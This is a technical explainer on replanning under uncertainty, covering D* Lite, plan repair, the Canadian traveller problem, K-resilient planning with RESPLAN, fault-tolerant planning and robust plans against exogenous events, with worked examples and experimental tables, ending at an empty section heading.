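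D* Lite searches backwards from the goal, so it stores the cost of getting from each state to the goal, which doesn't depend on where the robot is. A forward search stores the cost of getting from the start to each state, and those costs stop being useful once the robot moves, because its new position becomes the start.

For each state *s*, the algorithm keeps two estimates of that remaining cost. The first, *g*(*s*), is the value from the last time the algorithm processed the state. (In the earlier description of A*, *g* measured the cost from the start instead.) The second looks one step ahead:

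*rhs*(*s*) = the minimum, over all successors *s′* of *s*, of *c*(*s*, *s′*) + *g*(*s′*),

with *rhs* = 0 at the goal. When a road closes, its cost *c* becomes infinite. The *rhs* value at the end of the road changes at once, while *g* still holds the old figure. A state whose two estimates differ is inconsistent, and a priority queue holds exactly the inconsistent states.

The queue ranks states by min(*g*, *rhs*) + *h*, where *h* is a heuristic estimate of the cost from the robot's current position to the state. Ties go to the state with the smaller min(*g*, *rhs*). The algorithm repeatedly takes the first state from the queue and does one of two things:

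- If *g* is larger than *rhs*, a cheaper route has turned up, and the algorithm sets *g* to *rhs*.
- If *g* is smaller than *rhs*, the old route has become more expensive. The algorithm sets *g* to infinity, and the state usually returns to the queue to receive a new value later.

In both cases it then updates the *rhs* values of the states that lead directly to this one. It stops when the robot's state is consistent and nothing in the queue ranks ahead of that state. The robot moves to the neighbour with the lowest *c* + *g*.

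The queue's order depends on the robot's position, so the algorithm would have to reorder it after every move. D* Lite avoids this by increasing each new entry's priority value by the estimated distance the robot has travelled, which leaves the existing entries in a usable order.

These are the values of *g* on the road network with *h* = 0 everywhere:

| | T | A | B | S | States processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
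| First search | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | T, A, B, S |
| After finding A–T closed | 0 | 6 | 4 | 8 | A twice |
| After finding B–T closed | 0 | 16 | 17 | 12 | A, B and S twice each |

The first closure raises *rhs* at A from 4 to 6, which is the cost of going through B. The algorithm sets *g* at A to infinity, then to 6, and stops. The value of 8 at S is now wrong, since the best open route from there costs 9. S is in the queue, but its rank of 8 puts it behind the driver's state at 6, so the algorithm doesn't update it. B never enters the queue because its estimate is still right. By the time of the second closure, the cheapest known routes from A, B and S all use B–T, so the algorithm has to revise all three.

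Koenig and Likhachev proved that each repair processes a state at most twice, never processes a state whose *g* was already correct, and leaves the robot with a shortest path given what it knows. A* processes each state at most once, so a repair that affects nearly every state can take longer than a new A* search.

In the experiments, repairs usually took much less computation. The figures are totals for a whole journey, averaged over 500 runs on random grids of 129 × 129 cells in which each cell had a 40% chance of being impassable.

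| Method | Planning time (ms) | Cells processed |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 302.30 | 845,433 |
| A*, searching from the goal | 10.55 | 17,096 |
| A*, searching from the robot | 7.29 | 8,722 |
| D* | 4.28 | 2,138 |
| D* Lite | 2.82 | 2,856 |

The number of cells processed can be a misleading measure of replanning time when checking whether a move is possible is slow, for example because the robot has to test it for collisions. *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (2022) describes GD*, a variant that first gives changed edges an optimistic cost to avoid evaluating most of them. In one small example, D* Lite processed 7 states and evaluated 82 edges to replan, while GD* processed 18 states but evaluated only 4 edges.

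### Repairing the old plan

D* Lite works well on maps, where there is one goal state and each place's neighbours are easy to list. A general planning task can have millions of states, many of which satisfy the goal. Planners for such tasks usually replan from scratch or try to repair the old plan.

Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, repairing an old plan gives no provable gain in efficiency over generating a new one. The old plan may be useless, and a repair algorithm then has to solve the new task from scratch, so an algorithm that was always fast at repair would be fast at planning too. Nebel and Koehler also showed that repair can be harder than planning from scratch if the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible.

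There is another reason to repair a plan. People may have checked it, and colleagues or other machines may have arranged their own work around it. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, look for the new plan that differs least from the old one. They measure the distance between plans π and π′ as

*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

which is the number of old actions left out plus the number of new actions put in. Repetitions count, but order doesn't.

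In one example, an agent has a seven-move plan for fetching a key and discovers a wall after the first move. It could finish in six moves by a different path, at a distance of 11 from the old plan. Walking around the wall and rejoining the old path would take eight moves, but at a distance of only 7. The most stable plan is therefore not always the shortest, and a defender has to decide which property matters more.

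Saetti and Scala turn repair into an ordinary planning task whose plan cost equals this distance. Using an action from the old plan costs 0. Adding a new action, or repeating an old one more often than before, costs 1. After reaching the goal, the planner must apply a dummy action, also at cost 1, for each unused action of the old plan. An optimal planner therefore returns a plan as close as possible to the old one. The task omits the original action costs, so this guarantee doesn't limit what the repaired plan costs to execute.

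Tests of the method used tasks from the 2018 planning competition, with each initial state changed by applying one, two or five random actions. The table shows how many of 106 tasks each approach solved within 30 minutes. Delfi1 won that competition, and blind A* is A* with an uninformative heuristic.

| Random actions | Delfi1, replanning | Delfi1, repair | Blind A*, replanning | Blind A*, repair |
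|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 83 | 60 | 75 |
| 2 | 82 | 75 | 62 | 65 |
| 5 | 79 | 71 | 59 | 53 |

Repair helped the weaker planner most, and only when the change was small, but it kept plans stable. On tasks that Delfi1 solved both ways, the average distance fell from 28.5 to 5.2 in Agricola, a farming domain, and from 28.9 to 0.7 in Termes, where robots build structures from blocks. With the satisficing planner Lama, repair reduced the distance in every domain except Termes, where it rose from 683 to 1,028. Saetti and Scala suggest that the very long input plans there gave the search little useful guidance.

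The changes in these tests were random. An adversary would choose changes that invalidate as much of the old plan as possible, and the results for five random actions suggest that repair loses its advantage in that case.

### The Canadian traveller problem

D* Lite finds the best route given what the driver knows, but the driver's trip still totalled 23 instead of 12. Researchers study how large this gap can get through the Canadian traveller problem, which Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1991. A traveller has a complete map of two-way roads, but snow has closed up to *k* of them. The traveller discovers each closure on reaching one end of the road, closures are permanent, and at least one route to the destination stays open. A strategy's competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of the length of the traveller's trip to the length of the best open route.

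No deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below 2*k* + 1. Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris (2022), in *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions*, credit the result to Westphal and show the kind of map that proves it. The map has *k* + 1 separate routes to the destination, each of length 1, and each can be closed at its far end. The adversary can work out the order in which a deterministic strategy will try the routes, and closes the first *k*. The traveller goes to the end of each closed route and back, then takes the last route, for a total distance of 2*k* + 1. The open route has length 1, so the ratio is 2*k* + 1.

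A simple strategy achieves this ratio. The traveller follows the shortest route, returns to the start after discovering a closure, and then takes the shortest route that avoids all known closures. No route the traveller tries is longer than the shortest open route, because the open route was always among the options. A failed attempt, including the return, therefore covers at most twice that length. There are at most *k* failures and one success, so the total distance is at most 2*k* + 1 times the length of the shortest open route.

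The greedy strategy of taking the shortest route from the current position, as most drivers would, has a far worse guarantee than returning to the start after every closure. *The canadian traveller problem and its competitive analysis* (2009) gives its exact competitive ratio as 2^(*k*+1) − 1. The ratio is exponential because each closure can roughly double the distance travelled. Let the best open route have length 1, and suppose the driver has travelled a distance *x* before finding a closure. The driver could go back to the start and take the best route for *x* + 1, so the greedy choice looks no longer than that. If it also turns out to be closed, just before the destination, the total has grown from *x* to as much as 2*x* + 1. The worst totals are then 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

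The table compares these ratios with those for strategies that make random choices.

| Closures | Greedy | Return to start | Best known randomised strategy | Lower bound for any randomised strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 63 | 11 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 21 | 18.1 | 11 |

A strategy with a better worst-case ratio can still have a higher cost on some maps. With A–T and B–T closed, the greedy driver's route costs 23, or 1.92 times the hindsight optimum. Returning to S after each discovery costs 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 12 = 30, or 2.5 times the optimum. For this network and two closures, the best deterministic strategy is to take the direct road if it is open, which never costs more than 1.5 times the optimum. According to *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024), Bar-Noy and Schieber proved that finding the best strategy for a given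 map is PSPACE-complete when *k* is part of the input, though an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time for any fixed *k*.

The greedy strategy can also do badly on city streets. Its ratio is 3 on rectangular grids when there are few closures relative to the distance between start and destination. But Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko (2026), in *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids*, show that its ratio is at least (2*k* + 1)/5 on square grids without that restriction. In their example, the destination is three blocks away behind a long wall of closed roads. At each junction, the shortest route not known to be closed goes one block further along the wall, so the driver keeps going in the same direction, although a five-block route was open in the other direction.

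Their own strategy first explores a limited square around the start. If no route exists inside it, the traveller goes back and tries again in a square twice as wide. This keeps the ratio proportional to √*k*, and no deterministic strategy can do better by more than a constant factor. The result requires all blocks to have the same length and the grid to have no holes. Without either condition, the ratio again grows in proportion to *k*.

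### Choosing routes at random

Randomisation helps because the adversary can't tell which route the traveller will try last. Suppose there are *k* + 1 separate routes of length 1, of which *k* are closed. A traveller who tries them in random order fails *k*/2 times on average. Each failure adds 2 to the distance travelled and the successful trip adds 1, so the expected total is *k* + 1. Westphal proved that no randomised strategy can guarantee a lower expected distance in general.

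Routes usually share roads, so whether any strategy achieves *k* + 1 on every map is a separate question. In *Canadians Should Travel Randomly*, Demaine, Huang and colleagues achieved a ratio of (1 + √2/2)*k* + 1, or about 1.71*k* + 1. Their algorithm collects all routes up to √2 times as long as the shortest one. It chooses at random between following a shortest route and working through the others in a partly random order, returning to the start when an attempt fails. Its running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it grows with the lengths of the roads themselves and not just with the number of digits needed to write them. A polynomial-time version improves on 2*k* + 1 by only a vanishing amount.

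The traveller also has to remember earlier moves. Bampis and colleagues cite a proof that a randomised strategy whose decisions don't depend on them cannot achieve a ratio better than 2*k* plus a constant.

These gains hold only if the adversary picks the closures without seeing the traveller's random choices. An online adversary who watches the traveller can wait until a route is nearly complete and then close its last road. On the map with *k* + 1 separate routes, this brings the distance travelled back to 2*k* + 1 times the length of the shortest open route, whatever order the traveller chooses. Watching doesn't help against a deterministic strategy, because the adversary can already predict every move.

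### Using replanning against the driver

An adversary can lengthen a replanning driver's route by letting the driver discover closures one at a time. On the road network, the greedy driver's route totals up to 10 with one hidden closure, 23 with two and 30 with three, if the destination stays reachable. To force a total of 30, the adversary closes A–T, A–B and B–T. The driver goes to A, back through S to B, back to S, and then takes the direct road.

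If roads can reopen, the journey may never end. Suppose the adversary closes A–T when the driver reaches A, and the driver sets off for B. The adversary then reopens A–T and closes B–T. The driver learns this at B and returns to A, because the route through A costs 6 and the route through S costs 17. The adversary can repeat this forever with only one road closed at a time, so a limit on simultaneous closures would not stop the attack. D* Lite would not help either, since it would correctly compute each new plan, and each plan is already optimal for the current map. The argument that the loop must end relies on the driver learning about each road only once, which is no longer true. A limit on the total number of closures would stop the attack.

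False reports can cause the same back-and-forth even when no road is closed, if the driver can't see from the junction whether a reported jam is real. A driver who ignores all reports avoids this but loses the benefit of true ones. Bampis and colleagues worked out the exact trade-off for reports about closures. If a deterministic strategy has a ratio below 1 + ε when all reports are true, its ratio can be as high as 2*k* − 1 + 4*k*/ε when as few as two are false.

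For example, take *k* = 2 and ε = 0.5. Two short routes of length 1 are reportedly closed, and a long route of length 8 is reportedly open. If the reports are true, a driver who checks both short routes first travels 2 + 2 + 8 = 12, which is 1.5 times the optimum. To stay below that ratio, the driver has to try the long route before checking both short ones. The adversary closes the long route at its far end and leaves open the short route that the driver tries last. The driver travels 19, although the shortest open route has length 1. A driver who ignored the reports would have travelled at most 5.

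The strategy that achieves this trade-off tries the shortest routes first, even if they are reported closed. Before each attempt, it adds the length of the next return trip to the total so far. If the sum reaches ε times the length of the shortest route reported open, it tries that route instead. If that route turns out to be closed, it goes back to the others. A smaller ε means more trust in the reports and a larger loss when they are false.

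An adversary can also target the time spent replanning. *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods* (2026) links the savings from D* Lite to the number of changed edges, but on the road network one closure made the algorithm process a single state twice, while the next made it process three states twice each. *Static and Dynamic Path Planning Using Incremental Heuristic Search* (2018) notes that replanning takes more computation when changes occur near the goal, where many routes meet. In Koenig and Likhachev's experiments the robot discovered obstacles right next to itself, which is the favourable case. An adversary who can falsify a traffic feed can change roads near the destination as often as it likes, forcing the vehicle to wait for each new plan or keep following an old one.

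Replanning offers least protection against dead ends. The competitive ratios apply only if the traveller can always turn back. If the adversary waits until the driver reaches A and then closes all three roads there, the driver is stuck. The same three closures before departure would have left the route through B open at a cost of 9. In other planning tasks, the planner's own actions can be irreversible. A vehicle can burn the fuel it would need for a detour, and in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner can never come out. D* Lite can detect that no known path remains, because the estimate at the robot's position becomes infinite, but it can't undo the moves that led there. Avoiding such states requires a planner that accounts for possible failures before it chooses the first action.

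## Plans that can always be repaired after a limited number of failures

A planner can avoid dead ends by checking, before the first action, that every state along its plan leaves enough alternatives. Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, turned this check into a planning problem. They look for a K-resilient plan, which means that the planner can still reach the goal, replanning if needed, after up to *K* actions fail. A failed action leaves the state unchanged, and the planner can never use it again. In one of their examples, a driver arrives at a petrol station and finds that its payment system is down.

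Each failure removes one action while the plan is being carried out, so *K* is the maximum number of actions the adversary can remove. The adversary gains nothing by removing an action before the driver tries it, because the driver either still finds out on trying it or learns of the removal sooner and can plan around it. A *K*-resilient plan therefore also leaves the goal reachable if the adversary makes all *K* removals before the driver departs.

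An adversary can keep a replanning driver shuttling between A and B by closing and reopening A–T and B–T. The ban on retries stops this attack, because the driver takes the direct road from S once each of those roads has failed once. But the driver also ignores roads that really have reopened.

### Which states are resilient

Aineto and colleagues define resilience recursively:

- A goal state is *k*-resilient for every *k*.
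- Any other state is 0-resilient if some plan leads from it to the goal.
- Any other state is *k*-resilient, for *k* ≥ 1, if it has an applicable action *a* that meets two conditions. The state that *a* leads to must be *k*-resilient, in case *a* succeeds. The current state must be (*k* − 1)-resilient in the task without *a*, in case *a* fails.

A plan is K-resilient if every state it passes through is K-resilient.

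The paper's example is a map of seven locations, A to G, with roads, railways and flights between them. (Its A and B are not the ones on the road network.) A traveller wants to get from A to G. Two of the possible routes, A–B–D–G and A–B–F–G, take three moves each, so a planner that counts only moves ranks them equally.

The route through F is only 0-resilient, because the train is the only way from F to G and the traveller is stuck if it fails. D is 2-resilient, because the traveller can go from D to G by car, or by train if the car fails. If both fail, the traveller can drive to F and take the train from there. F is acceptable at that point because the adversary has no failures left.

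B is 2-resilient for a similar reason. If the road from B to D fails, the traveller can drive to C, which is 1-resilient. If the road to C fails as well, the traveller can still take a train to F and another from F to G. A is 2-resilient too, so the route A–B–D–G is 2-resilient.

On the road network, every plan is 2-resilient. S, A and B each have three routes to T with no road in common, so two failures cannot block all three. No plan is 3-resilient, because three failures at one place trap the driver there.

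### The RESPLAN algorithm

RESPLAN, the algorithm that Aineto and colleagues propose, checks whether the initial state is K-resilient by repeatedly calling a classical planner. Its nodes have the form ⟨*s*, *k*, *V*⟩, where *s* is a state, *k* is the number of failures the adversary has left, and *V* is the set of actions that have already failed. For each node, the algorithm has to determine whether *s* is *k*-resilient in the task without the actions in *V*.

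The algorithm keeps a stack of open nodes, a set of proved nodes and a set of refuted nodes. It starts with the initial state, *K* failures and no forbidden actions, and repeats these steps until the stack is empty:

1. Take the top node ⟨*s*, *k*, *V*⟩ off the stack, and discard it if it is already in the proved or refuted set.
2. Look for an action that meets both conditions of the definition according to the nodes proved so far. If there is one, add the node to the proved set.
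3. Otherwise, call the classical planner for a plan from *s* that uses no action in *V* and avoids every state already refuted for the same *k* and *V*.
4. If no such plan exists, add the node to the refuted set.
5. If a plan exists and *k* = 0, add every state on the plan to the proved set.
6. If a plan exists and *k* ≥ 1, put two nodes on the stack for each state on it before the goal. One has the same *k* and *V*. The other has one failure fewer and adds the planned action to *V*.

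The most recent nodes come off the stack first, so RESPLAN checks the end of a plan before its beginning. These are the main steps of a run on the seven-location map with *K* = 2:

| State | Failures left | Forbidden actions | Planner's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | none | A–B–F–G | check the states on this route |
| F | 1 | train F–G | no plan | refuted |
| B | 2 | none | B–D–G, avoiding F | check the states on this route |
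| D | 1 | car D–G | train D–G | check D without the train |
| D | 0 | car D–G, train D–G | D–F–G | proved |
| D | 1 | car D–G | not needed | proved |
| D | 2 | none | not needed | proved |

RESPLAN then proves B and A in the same way and returns A–B–D–G.

The planner avoided F in the third row because RESPLAN passes refutations on to related nodes. Forbidding one more action lowers a state's resilience by at most one. So if a state is not *k*-resilient with *n* actions forbidden, it is not (*k* + *n*)-resilient when all of them are allowed. F is not 1-resilient without the train, so it is not 2-resilient with the train either. Each refutation settles 2ⁿ nodes, one for every subset of the *n* forbidden actions.

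Reusing results matters because the number of possible failure sequences grows exponentially with *K*. Many of these sequences lead to the same node because the order in which actions failed makes no difference.

Once RESPLAN has proved that the initial state is K-resilient, it builds the plan by moving from one K-resilient state to another until it reaches the goal. The published pseudocode allows any such move, so the plan could send the driver back and forth on a two-way road. RESPLAN can avoid this by always moving to the state it proved K-resilient earliest.

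Aineto and colleagues proved that RESPLAN finds a K-resilient plan whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The proof assumes that the classical planner can also recognise when a task has no plan, and doing so can be much slower than finding a plan.

### Results on 136 tasks

An alternative is to translate the problem into fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, in which an action can have several possible outcomes and the actual outcome is observable. The solution is a policy, which is called strong if it reaches the goal whatever the outcomes are. The translation gives every action a second outcome that only records the action as failed, and a precondition then prevents the action from being used again. After *K* failures, a counter disables these second outcomes.

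Aineto and colleagues compared RESPLAN with two FOND planners, MyND and FOND-SAT, on these translated tasks. They used 106 tasks from planning competitions and 30 new ones with plenty of spare equipment, and allowed 30 minutes and 32 GB of memory per task. FOND-SAT cannot prove that a task has no solution.

| *K* | Solved: RESPLAN | Solved: MyND | Solved: FOND-SAT | Proved unsolvable: RESPLAN | Proved unsolvable: MyND |
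|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

RESPLAN was far better than MyND at finding resilient plans, and for *K* = 1 it found 63 of its 85 plans in less than 10 seconds. MyND was slightly better at proving that no resilient plan exists. Aineto and colleagues attribute this to RESPLAN starting at the end of a plan. For high values of *K*, it can spend most of its time proving that the last part of a plan is resilient before finding that an earlier part is not.

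The results differ greatly between the two groups of tasks. On the 30 tasks with spare equipment, RESPLAN found 29 plans for *K* = 1, 29 for *K* = 2, 21 for *K* = 3 and 9 for *K* = 4. On the competition tasks, it found 56 for *K* = 1, 12 for *K* = 2 and none for *K* = 3 or *K* = 4. The paper describes these tasks as becoming unsolvable as *K* rises, but the planners proved at most 24 of the 106 tasks unsolvable for *K* = 4. For tasks with neither a plan nor a proof, a defender would not know whether a 4-resilient plan exists.

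Two later papers from the same group address the unsolvable cases with landmarks, facts that every plan must make true at some point. Rovetta's (2025) doctoral paper, also titled *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, proposes using landmarks to find an upper bound on a state's resilience. On the road network, for example, every plan must make "at T" true, and only three actions add that fact. Three failures can remove them all, so no state outside T is more than 2-resilient, and a planner can reject *K* = 3 without searching.

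Rovetta, Gerevini and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Resilient Planning Through Landmarks and Regressed State Formulas*, added landmark pruning to RESPLAN and found that it helped most when no resilient plan existed. They also introduced regressed state formulas, which come from working backwards through a plan and collecting the facts that must hold in a state for the rest of the plan to succeed. RESPLAN can use these formulas to adapt earlier plans, so it needs fewer iterations when a resilient plan exists.

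FOND planners have also improved since the 2023 comparison. *FONDANT* (Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin, 2026) describes a planner that solved all 213 tasks in a standard test of strong planning, each in less than 13 seconds, while FOND-SAT solved 162. For nine other tasks, FONDANT proved within 4 seconds each that no strong policy exists, while FOND-SAT ran out of time on all nine. RESPLAN's lead over the best current FOND planners may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, but the tests did not include translated resilient planning tasks.

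### Faults that change the state

RESPLAN assumes that a failure does no harm, but a failed action can break something. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, had already introduced a model that allows for this. Each action has one primary effect, which normally occurs, and any number of secondary effects, which represent faults. An *n*-fault-tolerant plan reaches the goal if at most *n* faults occur. Jensen and colleagues compare this to a twin-engined aircraft, which can survive the loss of one engine but perhaps not of both.

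One of their test domains is a model of a steel plant in Ghent. If a ladle of molten iron fails to move along its track, nothing changes and the next attempt may succeed. If a treatment machine fails, the iron stays untreated and the machine breaks permanently. RESPLAN's failures lie between these two cases, because the action is lost for good but nothing else changes.

Checking whether a plan tolerates a single fault is easier than finding a plan that does. If a plan has 30 actions and each can go wrong in two ways, a defender needs at most 60 calls to a classical planner, one for each state that a fault could produce. But if the planner finds no way to the goal from one of those states, the defender has to look for a different plan, and there may be a huge number of candidates.

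For *n* = 1, Jensen and colleagues developed an algorithm that builds two policies backwards from the goal, one for use before any fault and one for use afterwards. It adds an action to the first policy only if the second can already reach the goal from every state that a fault in that action could cause. On the steel plant, a version with a heuristic was the only one of four algorithms that performed well. When Aineto and colleagues later tested Jensen and colleagues' specialised algorithms, none could solve even the smallest task.

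A planning algorithm can find a fault-tolerant plan only if the system itself has enough redundancy. In a model of NASA's Deep Space One probe, Jensen and colleagues could include only two of the four original types of error, because the electrical system could not recover from the others.

### Translating fault tolerance into classical planning

Domshlak (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Planning: Complexity and Compilation*, generalised the model by assigning a number of exceptions to each possible effect. Primary effects count as 0, and a plan must reach the goal whenever the total number of exceptions is at most κ. In one example, a robot can get flat tyres. For κ = 0 it drives straight to its goal, for κ = 1 it picks up a spare tyre on the way, and for κ = 2 it first makes a detour to collect a second spare.

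Domshlak proved that if every action has exactly one primary effect, deciding whether a tolerant plan exists is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. An algorithm can follow the fault-free execution and, at each action, check separately what happens after each possible fault. It only has to store one state and one step counter for each fault so far. Aineto and colleagues point out that resilient planning is a special case of this model, so it is PSPACE-complete too. FOND planning in general is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. With two or more primary effects per action, fault-tolerant planning is at least that hard.

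The low complexity suggests that a classical planner could solve these tasks directly, but a classical plan is a single sequence, whereas a fault-tolerant plan branches wherever a fault can occur. Domshlak's translation puts the branches one after another. When each action has at most one fault, which counts as one exception, the translated task contains κ + 1 copies of the original facts and actions. Copy 0 describes what happens without faults, copy 1 what happens after one fault, and so on.

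Suppose a robot with a spare tyre has to make one move, which may give it a flat tyre and leave it where it was. For κ = 1, the classical plan has five steps:

1. Move in copy 0. This takes the robot to its goal in copy 0, and also opens copy 1 with the robot at the start with a flat tyre.
2. Change the tyre in copy 1.
3. Move in copy 1.
4. Close copy 1, which is possible because the robot has reached its goal there.
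5. Close copy 0.

The planner must finish the highest-numbered open copy first so that it can reuse that copy for the next branch. If actions can have up to *b* different outcomes, the translation needs κ(*b* − 1) + 1 copies. With κ = 4 and *b* = 2, a task with 500 actions grows to about 2,500. The translation is therefore efficient when *b* is small, but the plans become much longer. If every branch takes 30 actions, a plan that tolerates one fault can have about 930 steps, and one that tolerates two can have about 28,000.

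Domshlak tested the translation on 30 grid maps with unsafe roads and ten spare tyres, with a limit of ten minutes. The classical planner Fast Downward either found a plan or proved that none exists in all 30 translated tasks for κ = 1, and in 28 for both κ = 2 and κ = 4. Contingent-FF, a planner for uncertain outcomes, did this in 8, 5 and 3 tasks without the translation. It also proved that 29 of the maps have no plan that works for an unlimited number of faults.

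The same translation applies to resilient planning if a failure deletes a fact indicating that the action still works. Aineto and colleagues did not include this approach in their comparison, so how it compares with RESPLAN is an open question.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

K-resilience ensures that the goal stays reachable but does not limit the cost of reaching it. All three plans in the table below are 2-resilient. The last column gives the cost that the adversary can force with two failures if the driver replans as well as possible and failed attempts cost nothing.

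| Plan | Cost without failures | Worst cost with two failures |
|---|---|---|
| S–A–T | 8 | 20 |
| S–B–T | 9 | 22 |
| S–T | 12 | 12 |

A driver with enough fuel for a cost of 15 should take the direct road, but nothing in RESPLAN favors it. Aineto and Scala (2025), in *Cost-Optimal FOND Planning as Bi-Objective Best-First Search*, rate a policy by its lowest and highest possible costs, and search for policies where neither cost can be reduced without raising the other. A defender could apply this method to resilient planning tasks after translating them. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) takes a more local approach, examining whether the agent can undo an action's outcomes within a fixed cost.

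An adversary can also exploit the assumption that failures do no harm. If the driver gets almost to A before discovering that the road from S is blocked, turning back can bring the cost of the failed attempt to almost 8. The driver is then back at S, formally in the same state, but may no longer have enough fuel for the alternatives. A fault-tolerant model can include the lost fuel as a secondary effect, but it protects only against the faults that somebody listed, while RESPLAN needs no description of what might go wrong.

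RESPLAN also depends on detecting each failure immediately. A false report of failure is no worse than a real failure, because in both cases the planner stops using the action and counts one failure towards *K*. A false report of success is more dangerous. Suppose the drive from S to A fails but the planner is told that the driver is at A. The next action, driving from A to T, fails because the driver isn't at A. The planner then stops using a working road and looks for another way out of A, even though the driver never got there.

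The budget itself can be misleading, because *K* counts actions and an attacker may be able to disable many of them at once. In the task with ten parcels, the car has 12 driving actions and 80 loading and unloading actions. An adversary who disables the car removes all 92, so even a 4-resilient plan offers no protection against a single flat tyre. In a fault-tolerant model, the same attack can count as one fault that deletes the fact "the car works". A defender should choose what counts as one failure according to what the adversary can do in one move. (If breakdowns are random, a planner can use their probabilities instead. Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators*, find policies under which a robot spares its most critical parts.)

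After *K* + 1 failures, the driver can still replan, but a route is no longer guaranteed to exist. One precaution is to prepare a less ambitious goal. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (2020) describes planners that fall back to weaker goals when their assumptions fail, and suggests that they could do so only after a set number of failures. A delivery driver might then give up on the last parcel but still get home.

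## Fixed plans that no outside event can invalidate

Replanning and K-resilient plans both need a planner that can detect problems and change the plan. But an underwater robot may see little of its surroundings, and nobody can rewrite emergency instructions halfway through an evacuation. In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (2024), Chrpa and Karpas studied robust plans, which are fixed sequences of actions that reach their goal whatever outside events occur.

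An event has preconditions and effects, like an action, but the agent doesn't control it. When its preconditions hold, it may or may not occur. Any number of events can occur between two actions, in any order that their preconditions allow. Chrpa and Karpas attribute events to "nature", which has no goal, but a robust plan must succeed in the worst case, so the guarantee also covers an adversary who chooses the events.

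Let δ(*S*) be the set of states that events can produce from the states in *S*, including those in *S* itself. For a plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and an initial state *I*, the possible states after each action are

*S*₀ = δ({*I*}) and *S*ᵢ = δ({the result of *aᵢ* in *s* : *s* ∈ *S*ᵢ₋₁}).

The plan is robust if every state in *S*ᵢ₋₁ satisfies the preconditions of *aᵢ*, for each *i*, and every state in *S*ₙ satisfies the goal.

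Chrpa and Karpas illustrate this with an underwater vehicle that collects samples on a grid while ships pass along fixed corridors. The vehicle can enter a cell only if the cell is free, and a ship that moves onto the vehicle destroys it. Suppose the vehicle has to travel along a row from column 1 to column 4, and a ship next to the row can move into column 3. *S*₀ contains two states, one with the ship in its original cell and one with the ship in column 3. The vehicle can move to column 2 in both states, but it can't move to column 3 if the ship is already there. This plan is therefore not robust, though one that stays out of the ship's corridor would be.

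Suppose the four roads in the network that the adversary can slow could instead close at any moment. The only robust plan would then be to take the direct road, with a travel time of 12 instead of 8. A driver who follows this plan doesn't need traffic reports, so false reports along the way can't cause a detour, although a false description of the roads before departure still could.

### Searching for a way to break the plan

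Checking the definition directly means listing every state that events can produce. Five ships that can each be in six cells already give up to 7,776 combinations. Chrpa and Karpas avoid the list by building a second planning task, the invalidating task, in which the planner plays the adversary:

- Every event becomes an ordinary action.
- The actions of the original plan are also available, but only in their original order.
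- For each precondition in the plan there is a "break" action, which the planner can use if the plan has reached that step and the precondition is false. The original goal counts as the precondition of one extra step at the end.
- The new goal is to use any break action.

For the vehicle and the ship, one solution to the invalidating task is that the vehicle moves to column 2, the ship moves into column 3, and the planner then uses the break action for "column 3 is free". The task has a solution exactly when some series of events can ruin the plan, so a plan is robust if its invalidating task has no solution. Any solution also shows the defender one way the plan can fail.

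This check is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. Polynomial memory is enough because the invalidating task is itself a planning task, not much larger than the original task and plan together. The check is also as hard as planning, because any planning task can be turned into a robustness check. All the task's actions become events, and an extra event raises a flag, initially lowered, once the task's goal holds. The agent has an empty plan, and its goal is that the flag stays lowered. The empty plan is robust if and only if the original task has no solution, so a fast robustness check would also quickly decide whether any given planning task is solvable.

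Confirming that a plan is robust is also difficult in practice, because the planner has to prove that no solution exists, and most planners are built to find solutions. Chrpa and Karpas count nine international competitions for solving planning tasks and only one for proving them unsolvable.

### A faster check that ignores deletions

Their second method runs in polynomial time. It describes a state by variables that each have one value at a time, such as a ship's position, and keeps a set of all the values that might be true:

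1. Start with the values in the initial state.
2. Add the effects of every event whose preconditions are all in the set, without removing anything. Repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Look at the preconditions of the next action. Each variable they mention must have exactly one value in the set, and it must be the required one. Otherwise, reject the plan.
4. Apply the action normally, replacing all the old values of each variable it changes with the new value. Then return to step 2.

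After the last action, the method expands the set once more and tests the goal in the same way. If every test passes, it accepts the plan.

A "yes" from this check is reliable because Step 2 never removes a value, so the set always contains every value that is possible at that point, and perhaps some that are not. If a variable has only one value in the set, no series of events can have changed it. Anyone can repeat the check without trusting the planner, so it also works as a certificate of robustness.

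The fast check can reject a safe plan. Suppose a ship is at the top of a corridor of five cells and has fuel for two moves. It can't get past the third cell, so the vehicle can safely cross at the fourth or fifth. But when the ship makes its first move, the fast check adds "one unit of fuel" to the set without removing "two units of fuel". The ship therefore never runs out of fuel in the check, which treats all five cells as reachable and rejects every crossing.

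The fast check does not account for an adversary using up its budget. If a saboteur needs three moves to reach a road but has the budget for only two, the check still classifies the road as vulnerable. It can therefore reject plans that an adversary with a limited budget cannot break.

### Finding a robust plan

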